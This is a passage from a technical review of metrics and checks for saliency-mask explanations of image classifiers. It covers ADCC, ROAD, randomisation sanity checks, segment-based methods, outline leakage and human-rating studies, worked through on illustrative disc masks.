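saliency score = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the mask's average value, which for a binary mask is the share of the image it covers, and p is the classifier's total probability for the classes present, computed on the masked image. Lower scores are better. The limit of 0.05 prevents a tiny mask from getting an arbitrarily good score.

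Above that limit, the score is the logarithm of a/p, so shrinking a mask improves the score whenever confidence falls by a smaller percentage than area does. The table compares this score with Average Drop, using natural logarithms.

| Score (lower is better) | Exact disc | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop, proportional classifier | 0% | 0% | 17% | 33% | 0% |
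| Average Drop, threshold classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Saliency score, proportional classifier | −1.85 | −1.66 | −1.61 | −1.85 | 0 |
| Saliency score, threshold classifier | −1.85 | −1.66 | −1.80 | −2.25 | 0 |

With the proportional classifier, mask C scores the same as the exact disc, because keeping only part of the disc reduces area and confidence in the same proportion. With the threshold classifier, mask C scores better than the exact disc, and a core with a radius of 36 pixels would score better still. A preference for small masks is reasonable if the classifier needs only the core, but it makes the score useless for checking whether a mask follows the object's outline.

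The same effect is visible in Stalder and colleagues' results for VOC and VGG-16:

| Mask | Saliency score |
|---|---|
| iGOS++ | −1.88 |
| Grad-CAM | −1.41 |
| Stalder and colleagues' Explainer | −1.32 |
| Human-drawn outline | −0.98 |
| Empty | −0.85 |
| RISE | −0.82 |
| Extremal Perturbations | −0.77 |
| RTIS | −0.31 |
| Full | 0.15 |

Three methods beat the human-drawn outline, including Grad-CAM, whose blurred edges the Explainer is supposed to improve on. An empty mask beats three of the other methods, although it shows the classifier a black image. Stalder and colleagues point out that a very small mask can score better than the outline, which puts their own method at a disadvantage because their method also marks less important regions.

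### Masking with the wrong class

Stalder and colleagues' most informative test uses masks for classes other than the one they are looking for. They chose five VOC classes (bottle, car, cat, dog and person). For each test image that contained one of these, they did the following with each method's masks:

1. Compute the mask for each of the five classes.
2. Binarise each mask at nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9.
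3. Show VGG-16 only the part of the image that the binary mask keeps.
4. Record the probability of the class that is in the image, and average it over thresholds and images.

In a photograph of a cat, applying the cat mask should preserve the classifier's probability for "cat", and applying the dog mask should sharply reduce it. VOC has 20 classes, so a classifier with no evidence would give each a probability of about 5 percent.

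| Masks | Cat images, cat mask | Cat images, dog mask | Dog images, dog mask | Dog images, cat mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full image) | 72.78 | 72.78 | 58.00 | 58.00 |
| Explainer | 60.55 | 6.33 | 57.60 | 5.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.74 | 8.99 | 41.88 | 8.23 |
| RISE | 49.61 | 41.89 | 45.12 | 23.72 |
| RTIS | 72.62 | 59.21 | 61.22 | 57.59 |

RTIS has the best results with the correct mask, since its cat masks preserve practically all of the cat's probability. But its dog masks also preserve most of it, and even its "person" masks leave the cat at 54.16 percent, so the masks must be keeping large parts of the image whatever class they are for. The Explainer loses some of the cat's probability with the correct mask, but all four of its wrong masks reduce it to between 5.7 and 6.4 percent.

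This test reveals when a mask for one class covers an object of another, which overlap scores missed. RTIS had the best IoU on VOC with this classifier, but the IoU test rewarded large masks, merged the masks of the classes present and ignored the masks of other classes, so it didn't penalize a dog mask for covering a cat. The classifier test penalizes this heavily, because any part of the cat that shows through the dog mask can raise the cat's probability.

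Leaks have to be large for the classifier to detect them, though. Suppose the test disc represents a dog, and a second disc of the same size, touching it, represents a cat. A dog mask that is 5 pixels too large all round uncovers 1.4 percent of the cat, and one that is 20 pixels too large uncovers 11 percent. A classifier would probably not recognise a cat from either. Many of the cat photographs presumably contain no dog, and for those the dog mask only has to be empty, which doesn't require a precise edge.

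Blur can lower the score because the score is averaged over nine thresholds, and the high ones cut a blurred mask down to its centre. Cut at 0.9, mask B keeps only a disc of radius 34, so the proportional classifier's confidence falls to 0.46. The average over all nine thresholds is 0.84, whereas any sharp mask that covers the full disc would get 1. This effect may explain some of the gap between Grad-CAM and the Explainer on the correct masks (43.74 against 60.55). Separate results for each threshold would show how much. For a method with nearly binary masks, they would barely change from one threshold to the next, which would support the claim of sharpness better than the averages do.

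### ADCC, ROAD and ARCC

Composite scores try to cover the weakness of one test with the strength of another. ADCC, which *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* introduced, combines Average Drop (AD) with two other quantities. Complexity (Cmx) is the map's average value, so smaller maps do better. Coherency (Chn) is the correlation between the map and a second map, which the same attribution method computes from the masked image. The score is a harmonic mean, which a single poor component can pull down sharply:

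ADCC = 3 / (1/Chn + 1/(1 − Cmx) + 1/(1 − AD))

A mask of 1 everywhere has an excellent Average Drop but the worst possible complexity, so its ADCC is close to 0. Domeniconi and colleagues found a trivial map that avoids this penalty. HalfCAM is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It only darkens the photograph, which most classifiers tolerate well. If confidence didn't change at all and coherency were perfect, its ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 1), or 0.75. Grad-CAM averaged 0.744 and Grad-CAM++ 0.730 in Khadka and colleagues' comparison of eight methods on VGG networks. When Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, its ADCC and Average Drop were comparable with those of real methods.

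They replace Average Drop with ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, an earlier test that removes pixels in two orders. One run removes the most relevant pixels first (MoRF), the other the least relevant first (LeRF). Removed pixels take on a noisy blend of their surroundings instead of black, so that the edit leaves fewer visible traces. With K as the set of shares to remove, here 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent,

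ROAD = average over K of (confidence after LeRF − confidence after MoRF)

ARCC = 3 / (1/Chn + 1/(1 − Cmx) + 1/ROAD)

HalfCAM barely ranks the pixels, so removing the "most" and "least" relevant ones should have similar effects. HalfCAM, a map of random values and a nearly full mask all scored low on ROAD and ARCC.

ROAD's steps are too coarse to detect an edge. Each step removes another fifth of the image (10,035 pixels), and mask A fits entirely within the first fifth. The table assumes perfect coherency and random tie-breaking.

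| Score | Exact disc | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD, proportional classifier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| ADCC, proportional classifier | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| ARCC, proportional classifier | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| ARCC, threshold classifier | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

ARCC does use the map's values, through complexity. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which brightened the faint areas. ROAD stayed at 0.71, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. On mask B, the same operation would move the 0.5 line outward by almost 20 pixels and lower ARCC from 0.94 to 0.89. Passing mask B through the S-shaped curve, which removes nearly all of its blur, would raise ARCC by only 0.003.

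Domeniconi and colleagues tested how reliable the scores are by computing them for ten attribution methods and four networks on their images of coloured shapes, where the relevant region is known. They then correlated each score with the cosine similarity between the map and the shape. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. On FunnyBirds, the dataset of artificial birds, ARCC and ROAD were about equally good, and Average Drop was last again. These results are solid evidence against Average Drop. They support using ARCC to judge whether a map finds the right region, but not to judge its edges, because cosine similarity itself gives the blurred mask B a higher score than the sharp mask A.

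Khadka and colleagues compare other saliency methods with DD-CAM, their own method, which looks for a smallest set of feature maps that preserves the classifier's prediction. On three convolutional networks, all eight methods had an ADCC between 0.765 and 0.809. On 1,000 chest x-rays, with another network, their IoU with radiologists' bounding boxes ranged from 0.049 to 0.263. Grad-CAM had one of the highest ADCC scores, 0.801, but an IoU of only 0.060. The different network and images could explain part of this contrast, and boxes are a poor reference for edges, but near-equal composite scores don't imply that maps mark the same pixels.

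### Moving the edge

The tests so far change large parts of the image, so the edge contributes little to the result. An evaluator could instead change only the edge. They would grow and shrink a binary mask in steps of a pixel or two, run the classifier on the part of the image each version keeps, and plot its confidence against the distance the edge moved.

With the proportional classifier, shrinking mask A has no effect for the first 5 pixels, then confidence falls by about 4 percentage points per pixel. Growing mask C raises confidence from 0.67 to 1 over 9 pixels and has no effect after that. In both cases the confidence curve bends at the disc's edge, so the mask's boundary error is the distance from its own edge to the bend, which can be measured without a drawn outline. With the threshold classifier, confidence would collapse at a radius of about 35 pixels, because a smaller centred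 disc is not enough for that classifier. Stalder and colleagues moved the edge of a blurred mask in a similar way by using nine thresholds, but they averaged the results, which hides any bend.

Real curves would be noisier, and it would take many photographs to see a bend of a few pixels. A classifier may also stay confident after a cut because the outline of what remains still looks like the object, so its response would come partly from the mask's shape.

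## Checking that a clean boundary comes from the classifier

A mask can follow an object's outline closely even if the classifier didn't influence where the edge falls. The edge may come from strong contrasts in the photograph, from a segmentation program, or from how the network that draws the mask was trained. An accurate outline can also distort tests on the classifier, because a cat-shaped hole looks like a cat whatever fills it. Each of these problems needs a different check.

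### Edges copied from the image

An edge detector, a simple program that marks abrupt changes of brightness in a picture, would find the rim of the test disc at radius 50 without any classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the output of an edge detector closely resembles some saliency maps, and proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the classifier at all.

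The parameter randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random values, recomputes the map for the same image and compares it with the original map. The main version starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, which took 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Similarity was measured by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, and by the directions of the edges in the maps.

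The data randomisation test trains a network of the same kind as the classifier on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network can only guess on new images. If a saliency method produces similar maps for it and for a properly trained network, those maps can't show how the classifier connects images with labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because it produced nearly the same crisp map whatever the weights were. Guided Grad-CAM also failed. It adds fine detail to a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map, so that detail barely depends on the weights.

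With integrated gradients, a bird's shape stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the values changed so much that the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost at once. The shape persisted partly because the method multiplies a gradient by each pixel's difference from a baseline image, which is usually black. If the test disc were white on a black background, the product would be 0 at every background pixel for any network, and the map would end exactly at radius 50.

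Convolution can also produce edges on its own. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter outputs are above zero. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes where the image changes, so the gradient map traces edges even if the filter is random. They tentatively suggest that deeper networks behave the same way.

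### Objections to the randomisation test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that random noise does extremely well on the test. SSIM includes a term for how strongly two patches vary together, which is zero for independent noise. Plain gradients are noisy, so noise may explain some of their success.

They also argued that a good map should keep part of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower ones remain intact. They kept VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised everything above it. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still marked facial features and the outline of a fish, and still ignored grass and the surface of a lake. Strong activations tend to dominate even when random weights follow. By their formula, if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as the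 same number of activations in another, the weaker group has only about a 3 percent chance of contributing more.

In a separate test, Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did much better on this test than three gradient methods that change more under randomisation. The researchers therefore recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect a map, not to rank methods.

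The choice of images also matters. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that many ImageNet photographs show one centred object, which even a random network may respond to. They placed two small photographs together, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and used only one to determine the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one, highlighting only the relevant photograph on the trained network but both on a random network. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the requirement may be too weak to separate methods.

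It is weaker still as a test of boundaries. A map can switch from the baboon to the espresso when the weights change but still take each object's outline from the photograph. An evaluator who cares about edges should compare them directly, for example by measuring what share of each mask's contour lies within 2 pixels of a strong edge in the image. If that share is as high with random weights as with trained ones, the close fit doesn't come from what the classifier learned.

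Papers still report the test as a general similarity score. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of its own model and compared the maps from before and after. Rank correlations were low and Pearson correlations were higher, but neither measures whether edges moved.

Learned explainers need a different version of the randomisation test. The Explainer of Stalder and colleagues receives only the image, so randomising the classifier afterwards can't change its masks. The informative test would be to train a new Explainer on a randomised classifier, or on one that had learned shuffled labels. If its masks still outlined objects neatly, the outlines would depend little on the original classifier. Training takes up to 12 hours on VOC, so this is practical. Stalder and colleagues cite the randomisation tests as a reason to distrust some older methods, but report no such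 test of their own. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports one for learned masks, which became less similar to the originals as more of the classifier's layers were randomised.

The supplement of Stalder and colleagues shows an image without a bottle for which the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60 percent and the Explainer also produced a strong bottle mask. This suggests that the Explainer had learned to reproduce the classifier's behaviour, although two networks trained on the same photographs could make the same mistake independently. The supplement also mentions rare images where the strongest mask belongs to a class other than the one the classifier rated most probable. The researchers suggest that the Explainer may have learned to detect the object in these images better than the classifier does, in which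 case the mask would segment the object well but explain the classifier's prediction poorly.

### Edges borrowed from a segmentation program

LIME, a widely used explanation method, avoids working with individual pixels. Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach*, describe how it handles an image:

1. A segmentation program divides the image into a few dozen pieces or fewer.
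2. LIME hides random selections of these pieces and records the classifier's response to each altered image.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts the response from which pieces were hidden.
4. It colours each piece according to its weight in that model.

XRAI, a later method, also ranks whole segments, using the gradient-based attribution inside them. In both methods, the classifier influences which segments are highlighted, but their borders come from the segmentation program.

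Suppose the program cuts out the test disc exactly and divides the background into nine pieces. If a classifier uses only the core of the disc, up to a radius of 41 pixels, its confidence drops to zero when the disc is removed, so LIME colours the whole disc. The mask has a Boundary IoU of 1.00 and a transition width of 0, but its edge is 9 pixels outside the region the classifier uses. A classifier that used only one pixel in the centre would get the same mask.

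The parameter randomisation test won't detect that a clean border comes from the segmentation. A random network would probably favour different segments, so the map would change and pass the test, but the new segments would have equally clean borders. The evaluator has to change the segmentation instead. If they move the disc's border in the segmentation outward by 5 pixels, LIME will return mask A, with no sign that the edge has become less accurate.

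Subdividing a segment is more informative. Splitting the disc at radius 41 gives a core and a ring. For the classifier that uses only the core, the ring gets a weight of 0 and LIME correctly returns mask C. For the proportional classifier, the core gets 0.67 and the ring 0.33. Colouring the segments by these weights makes the ring look half as important as the core, though each of its pixels matters just as much. Dividing each weight by its segment's area removes this false fade.

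Bhattacharya and colleagues criticise LIME's explanations as imprecise because they are no finer than whole segments. Their method, DAX, trains one small network to imitate the classifier near the image and another to produce a mask pixel by pixel. They report higher IoU with object outlines than any other method they tested. But they still obtain the classifier's responses by hiding whole segments, and they make those segments precise with Segment Anything, a network trained on a huge collection of outlines.

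In every altered image the classifier receives, the line between hidden and visible areas therefore follows a segment border. The classifier's responses can't show whether the evidence stops at that border or 10 pixels inside it. Any finer detail in the mask must come from the two small networks. Repeating the procedure with random blocks instead of segments would show how much of the mask's edge remains.

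### Edges produced by the explainer's training

Stalder and colleagues avoided borrowed outlines by training their segmentation network from scratch. Its training objective, however, rewards sharp masks directly. The objective has four terms:

loss = L_c + λ_e · L_e + λ_a · L_a + λ_tv · L_tv

where the λs set the relative weight of the terms.

- L_c is the classification loss on the part of the image that the mask keeps.
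- L_e is the average of p · log p over all classes, where p is a class's probability on the removed part. It rewards uncertainty there.
- L_a adds the average value of the merged mask for the classes present, the average value of the merged mask for the absent classes, and a penalty for masks outside certain area bounds.
- L_tv is the total variation per pixel of both merged masks, counted horizontally and vertically.

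Only the first two terms use the classifier. The others depend on the mask's values alone.

The area bounds are a minimum share a and a maximum share b of the image. To compute the penalty, the program sorts the mask's values from largest to smallest. It adds up how far the values in the top share a fall short of 1 and how far the values beyond the top share b exceed 0, then divides by the number of pixels. A mask of only 0s and 1s has a penalty of zero if its area is between the bounds. Stalder and colleagues state that this penalty, together with the total variation term, favours sharp transitions.

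The table shows the effect on the test masks, with bounds of 10 and 20 percent chosen for illustration.

| Quantity (lower is better) | Exact disc | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mask value | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| Penalty for the area bounds | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Total variation per pixel | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Only the blurred mask is penalised, and computing the penalty requires neither an image nor a classifier. For a continuous mask, each of these three quantities equals its average over the binary masks produced by thresholding that mask at every level between 0 and 1. So whatever the photograph shows, these terms penalise at least one of those binary masks no more than the original. Only the two classifier terms can favour a soft edge.

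The sharpness of these masks is therefore a weak reason to think that the classifier's evidence ends abruptly. The classifier terms do, however, influence where the edges fall. The leaking but sharp RTIS masks came from the same network with Dabkowski and Gal's objective, so changing the objective moved the edges without softening them.

Even a network trained from scratch has assumptions about how images look built into its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues cite experiments in which convolutional networks with random initial weights could remove noise from a picture or fill in its missing parts after training on that picture alone. An architecture designed for segmentation may tend to place mask edges along contrasts in the photograph.

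*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) restricts soft mask values even more. Its objective includes the sum of m − m² over all pixels, which is zero only if every value is 0 or 1. This is a quarter of 4m(1 − m), the expression that measures undecided pixels, so training minimises the same quantity that an evaluator would use to measure sharpness. The method then thresholds the mask. A perfect sharpness score for such a mask therefore reflects the method's design and isn't evidence that the clean boundary comes from the classifier.

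Suhail and colleagues' examples also show that the position of the edge can depend on the settings. With heavy weights on area and total variation, the mask for a dog covers only a small distinctive region. With lighter weights it includes more of the dog and some background, and with a still lighter weight on area it covers the whole animal. The classifier is the same frozen ResNet-18 throughout. Suhail and colleagues see the largest masks as a step towards segmentation. For an evaluator, the changes in the mask are a reason to train with several weightings and trust only the parts of the contour that stay in place.

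A stricter check would be to take a hand-built network like those of Zhang and colleagues and make pixels count for less and less towards the rim of each patch. If an explainer still drew an abrupt edge there, the sharpness would be coming from the explainer.

### Outlines that give the class away

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that a mask can convey a lot of information without showing any useful pixels. The paper examined methods that train two networks together, a selector that chooses which pixels to keep and a predictor that classifies the image from those pixels. One such method, L2X, reached 96.0 percent accuracy on handwritten digits even when it could keep only one pixel per image.

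The value of one pixel can't identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose, and the predictor had learned to decode it. These images have 784 pixels, far more positions than are needed to encode ten digits. Jethani and colleagues proved that on any dataset where the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution to a joint objective that penalises every extra pixel keeps at most one.

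Such methods can also leave out information needed to interpret the rest. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives an example in which temperature determines which drinks drive a café's profit. The selector can set the temperature to 0 on every warm day, and the predictor learns that 0 means warm. The explanation then marks temperature as irrelevant on those days, even though it mattered on all of them.

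The classifier in Stalder and colleagues' experiments can't learn a private code, because its weights are fixed, but it may already have learned to recognise silhouettes from ordinary photographs. When VOC images showed only the part inside the mask, VGG-16's F1 score fell from 74.2 to 72.8 and ResNet-50's from 78.2 to 73.2, with slightly adjusted decision thresholds. Stalder and colleagues take this as a sign that the masks do little harm to classification, but some of the preserved performance could come from the shape of the visible region.

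Filling the opening with flat grey, or with texture from an unrelated photograph, and running the classifier again would show how much the outline contributes on its own. The tests with wrong masks did not cover this case. They showed cats through cat masks (about 60 percent for "cat") and through dog masks (about 6 percent), but a cat was always present. If a cat-shaped opening with no cat in it scored near 6 percent, the outline would carry almost no information on its own, but if it scored 40 percent, much of the apparent faithfulness could come from the outline. Blurred masks have less of this problem because a soft edge made from a 7 by 7 grid can hardly reproduce the shape of an ear.

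The outline can also raise the loss for a good mask. If removing the cat leaves a black, cat-shaped hole, the classifier may recognise the cat from the hole, and L_e then penalises the Explainer for an accurate mask.

The same problem affects the ROAR (remove and retrain) test. The evaluator removes the most salient pixels from all the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left. A large drop in accuracy is supposed to show that the removed pixels mattered. But as Jethani and colleagues point out, the new classifier can learn to use the pattern of removed pixels. If the mask leaves a precise cat-shaped hole, the classifier could still recognize a cat from the hole's outline. Its accuracy would stay high, and the mask would appear to have missed the important pixels.

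To fix this, Jethani and colleagues train the evaluator separately. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, learns to classify images in which each pixel has a 50 percent chance of being removed regardless of the content, so the pattern of missing pixels carries no information about the class during training. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains its selector against a predictor of the same kind. Ellinson and colleagues object that such a predictor must handle an enormous number of possible subsets. The evaluator also gets little training on the kind of images that sharp masks produce, because scattered missing pixels look nothing like a single clean opening.

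*Hide&Seek* keeps the joint training but changes the replacement value. It mixes each feature with its replacement, as Fong and Vedaldi do, but draws the replacement at random instead of using a constant. If the draws fit the kept features perfectly, the predictor can't distinguish them from the original values, and nothing leaks. Such draws are hard to produce, so Ellinson and colleagues draw each feature's replacement independently from that feature's overall distribution. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features, and argue that a predictor would have to learn how all the features vary together before it could exploit the replacements.

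That argument is less reassuring for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are nearly always similar. Independent draws would surround the kept region with speckle, and a classifier trained on natural images could easily detect the outline. Their experiments are mainly on tables of numbers, and the only images are handwritten digits. Suhail and colleagues also randomise the background in one of their loss terms, which discourages reliance on a black surround but doesn't hide the outline. ROAD's noisy blend of surrounding colours does more to hide it. Hiding the outline completely would take a program that paints in a plausible background, and the evaluator would then have to check that the painted background contains no clues of its own.

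### Whether a sharp mask is still useful

A mask that passes all these checks is useful for many purposes, wherever its sharp edges came from. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on train tracks needs a mask that covers the tracks when the classifier uses them and leaves them out when it doesn't. With a hard-edged mask, they also don't have to choose a threshold. Even LIME's borrowed segments show reasonably well which pieces of the picture matter.

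The reply is weaker when the exact position of the edge matters, as with the border of a skin lesion. The checks can show that an edge came from something other than the classifier, but passing them doesn't prove that the edge is accurate to within a few pixels.

Repeated training would show how precisely the method can locate an edge. Suppose five Explainers, trained on the same classifier from different random starting weights, place the edge of the test disc at radii of 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54 pixels. Each mask is perfectly sharp, but their average falls from 1 to 0 in steps over 8 pixels. That width reflects the method's precision better than the sharpness of any single mask. On VOC, the five runs would take at most 60 hours of training.

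## Comparing masks by eye

Stalder and colleagues offered a visual comparison instead of a metric for edges. Their main figure shows fourteen VOC images with the merged masks that the Explainer and five other methods produced for VGG-16. They label two images, the horse and the boat, as failures. One of the five methods, RTIS, is their own adaptation of Dabkowski and Gal's method, because they could not use the original network with several classes per image. They adjusted only some of its settings, so the figure is weak evidence about masks from the original method.

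A figure like this is better evidence of sharpness than of boundary adherence. Grad-CAM maps are blurry in every image because their grid is coarse, so a few examples are enough to show the blur. How well a mask follows an object varies from image to image, so the choice of examples matters, and Stalder and colleagues do not explain how they chose theirs. If someone picked examples from the 210 VOC images with outlines, a method that beat its rivals on only 10 percent of them would still have 21 favorable examples, more than the twelve successes in the figure. Even if the fourteen images were a random sample, two failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 2 to 43 percent.

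The supplement does use random images, eight for each classifier, but shows only the Explainer's masks for them. It also contains further comparisons with the other methods. For ResNet-50 on COCO, Stalder and colleagues report that some of their masks have a spurious active area near the top, particularly in images with people. Looking at masks is most useful for finding errors like this. A stray region lowers the average score, but you can't tell from the score what went wrong, whereas anyone who sees several such masks will notice the pattern.

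Small errors are harder to see. In a figure that shows a 224-pixel image 2 centimetres wide, mask A's surplus rim is less than half a millimetre wide, mask C's missing ring is 0.8 millimetres wide, and mask B's fade is 3.6 millimetres wide. Readers would notice the fade first and might well rank B last, although its edge is the most accurately placed of the three.

### Colour scales and overlays

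*FM-G-CAM* (2023) reports that papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives usually display their maps in one of two colour scales, viridis or jet. It prefers viridis because jet's many colours can make a map confusing, but it presents this as an opinion, not a test result. Jet runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red. On mask B, it turns an even fade into coloured rings, with cyan at a radius of about 55 pixels and yellow at about 45. A viewer could take either ring for an edge, although the mask's value falls at a constant rate from 30 to 70 pixels. No one seems to have tested how often this misleads viewers of saliency maps.

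The limits of the colour scale matter as much as the colours. If a plotting program gives every value below 0.4 the lowest colour and every value above 0.6 the highest, mask B's fade looks 8 pixels wide instead of 40. Stretching the scale to each map's own minimum and maximum makes a faint map look as strong as one with high values.

Most figures lay the mask's colours over the photograph. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) notes that the colours of a jet overlay can interfere with those of the image, and that unimportant regions stay visible and can draw attention. Its alternative is to blur the unimportant regions. But blurring a plain sky changes nothing, so a mask that spills into the sky looks exact. Multiplying the image by the mask can mislead in the same way, because a black background stays black whatever the mask's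 value there.

### What viewers expect to see

Viewers usually know which object a mask is for, so a mask that covers the object looks right even if the classifier didn't use all of it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found that saliency maps led people to infer that the AI was correct, even when its prediction was wrong or uncertain.

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, compared people's ratings with two references. The first was the ordinary object outline. For the second, ten people per image circled the areas that best explained the object, and the researchers combined their drawings into a graded mask in which faces, for example, count for more than flanks. They trimmed these masks to the object's outline to remove shaky drawing, so both references end at the same edge and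 useful background earns no credit under either.

They then asked 200 people recruited online to rate Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. After four practice images, each person rated ten images from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with agreement between the heatmap and the graded mask, and at 0.27 with agreement between the heatmap and the object outline. Squaring these correlations, the graded mask accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in ratings and the outline for about 7 percent. The graded mask predicts people's ratings better, which makes it a better measure of plausibility, though not of faithfulness.

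The ratings were also biased. Nobody rated any map below 3, although several scored under 0.3 out of 1 against both references. Most of these maps marked only one of several animals in the picture. People were more critical of maps that missed part of the object than of maps that spilled into the background, which would favour mask A over mask C. They also rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the maps' measured errors did not explain the difference. LIME's maps have harder edges, so crispness alone evidently doesn't raise ratings, though the two methods also mark different regions.

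### Asking people to predict the classifier

A task with a correct answer is less open to these biases. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 166 graduates in information and communication technology to see maps from one of Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of twelve trials, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class with their maps. They estimated what percentage of that class ResNet-50 classifies correctly, then predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction.

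The researchers had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best, reasoning that human perception favours edges over surfaces. Its maps look like line drawings of the object. The table shows the results alongside some of the seven mathematical metrics the team computed for the same maps.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
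| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Share of saliency inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM, the blurriest of the three, gave people the most accurate estimates. Its lead over both other methods was statistically significant when people estimated the accuracy of a class, but for single photographs only its lead over LIME was significant. The three groups did not differ in trust or satisfaction. However, guided backpropagation, not Grad-CAM, had the best value on four of the seven metrics.

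This is weak evidence that blur helps, because the backgrounds also differed. Kares and colleagues laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, the LIME maps over a faint one, and the guided backpropagation maps over none, though all groups also saw the original separately. They acknowledge that this could explain part of Grad-CAM's lead. The benefit was small in any case, since random guessing would get 50 percent of the single photographs wrong. In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues likewise found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice some features the network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

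Kares and colleagues also tested whether each metric predicted how well people did within each group. For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people's estimates were better when a larger share of the saliency fell inside the object's box, with an error 1.4 to 1.8 points smaller for each 0.1 increase in that share. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME. Other results were the opposite of what would be expected, such as better insertion scores being associated with worse estimates for LIME.

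These 21 tests are weak evidence, because each metric had only twelve values per method, one for each class, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. One of the surprising results may also come from reading a metric backwards. The team takes a low "sparseness" value to mean a concise map, but if the value is a Gini index, as in common software, a high value means a concise map. People's better estimates for maps with high sparseness would then be what the researchers had expected. None of the seven metrics measures a boundary or the width of a transition.

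### Human rankings as a test of metrics

Human judgement can also be used to check a metric. *Enhanced-alignment Measure for Binary Foreground Map Evaluation* (Fan, Gong and colleagues, 2018) does this for salient object detection. Ten people ranked masks produced by detection networks, and the researchers kept only the masks whose order all ten agreed on. This left 185 images with three masks each.

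Their own measure, the enhanced-alignment measure, starts by subtracting from each mask its average value. With a for the result at a pixel of the reference and b for the result at the same pixel of the mask, it computes

ξ = 2ab / (a² + b²)

which is positive where the two agree and negative where they don't. The score is the average of (1 + ξ)² / 4 over all pixels. Mask A scores 0.96, mask C 0.89 and mask B, cut at 0.5, a perfect 1. An empty mask and a full one both score 0.25, so the measure avoids the rewards that accuracy and IoU give to such masks.

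For binary masks, a and b can each take only two values, which depend on the masks' areas. The score is therefore determined by the same four pixel counts as IoU, although Fan and colleagues present the measure as sensitive to structure as well as to single pixels. An exact disc with a stray square in the corner gets the same 0.96 as mask A, so the measure can't detect a misplaced edge any better than IoU can.

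The human rankings support this reading. Fan and colleagues score each metric as 1 minus the correlation between its ranking and the viewers' ranking, so 0 means the rankings are identical. Their measure scored 0.121, IoU 0.124, the structure measure 0.140 and the weighted F-measure 0.149. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three masks raises the score for that image by 0.5, so the gap between the new measure and IoU amounts to about one swap across all 185 images. Fan and colleagues call the differences statistically significant, but that is hard to believe of the difference between their measure and IoU.

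Unanimous rankings come from masks that differ plainly, and for those IoU, which only counts pixels, agrees with people nearly as well as any other metric. The rankings can't show which metric is best when two masks differ by a few pixels at the edge, because the ten viewers would probably have disagreed and the images would have been dropped. Every mask was also binary, so the comparison didn't cover blur.

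### No test of sharpness alone

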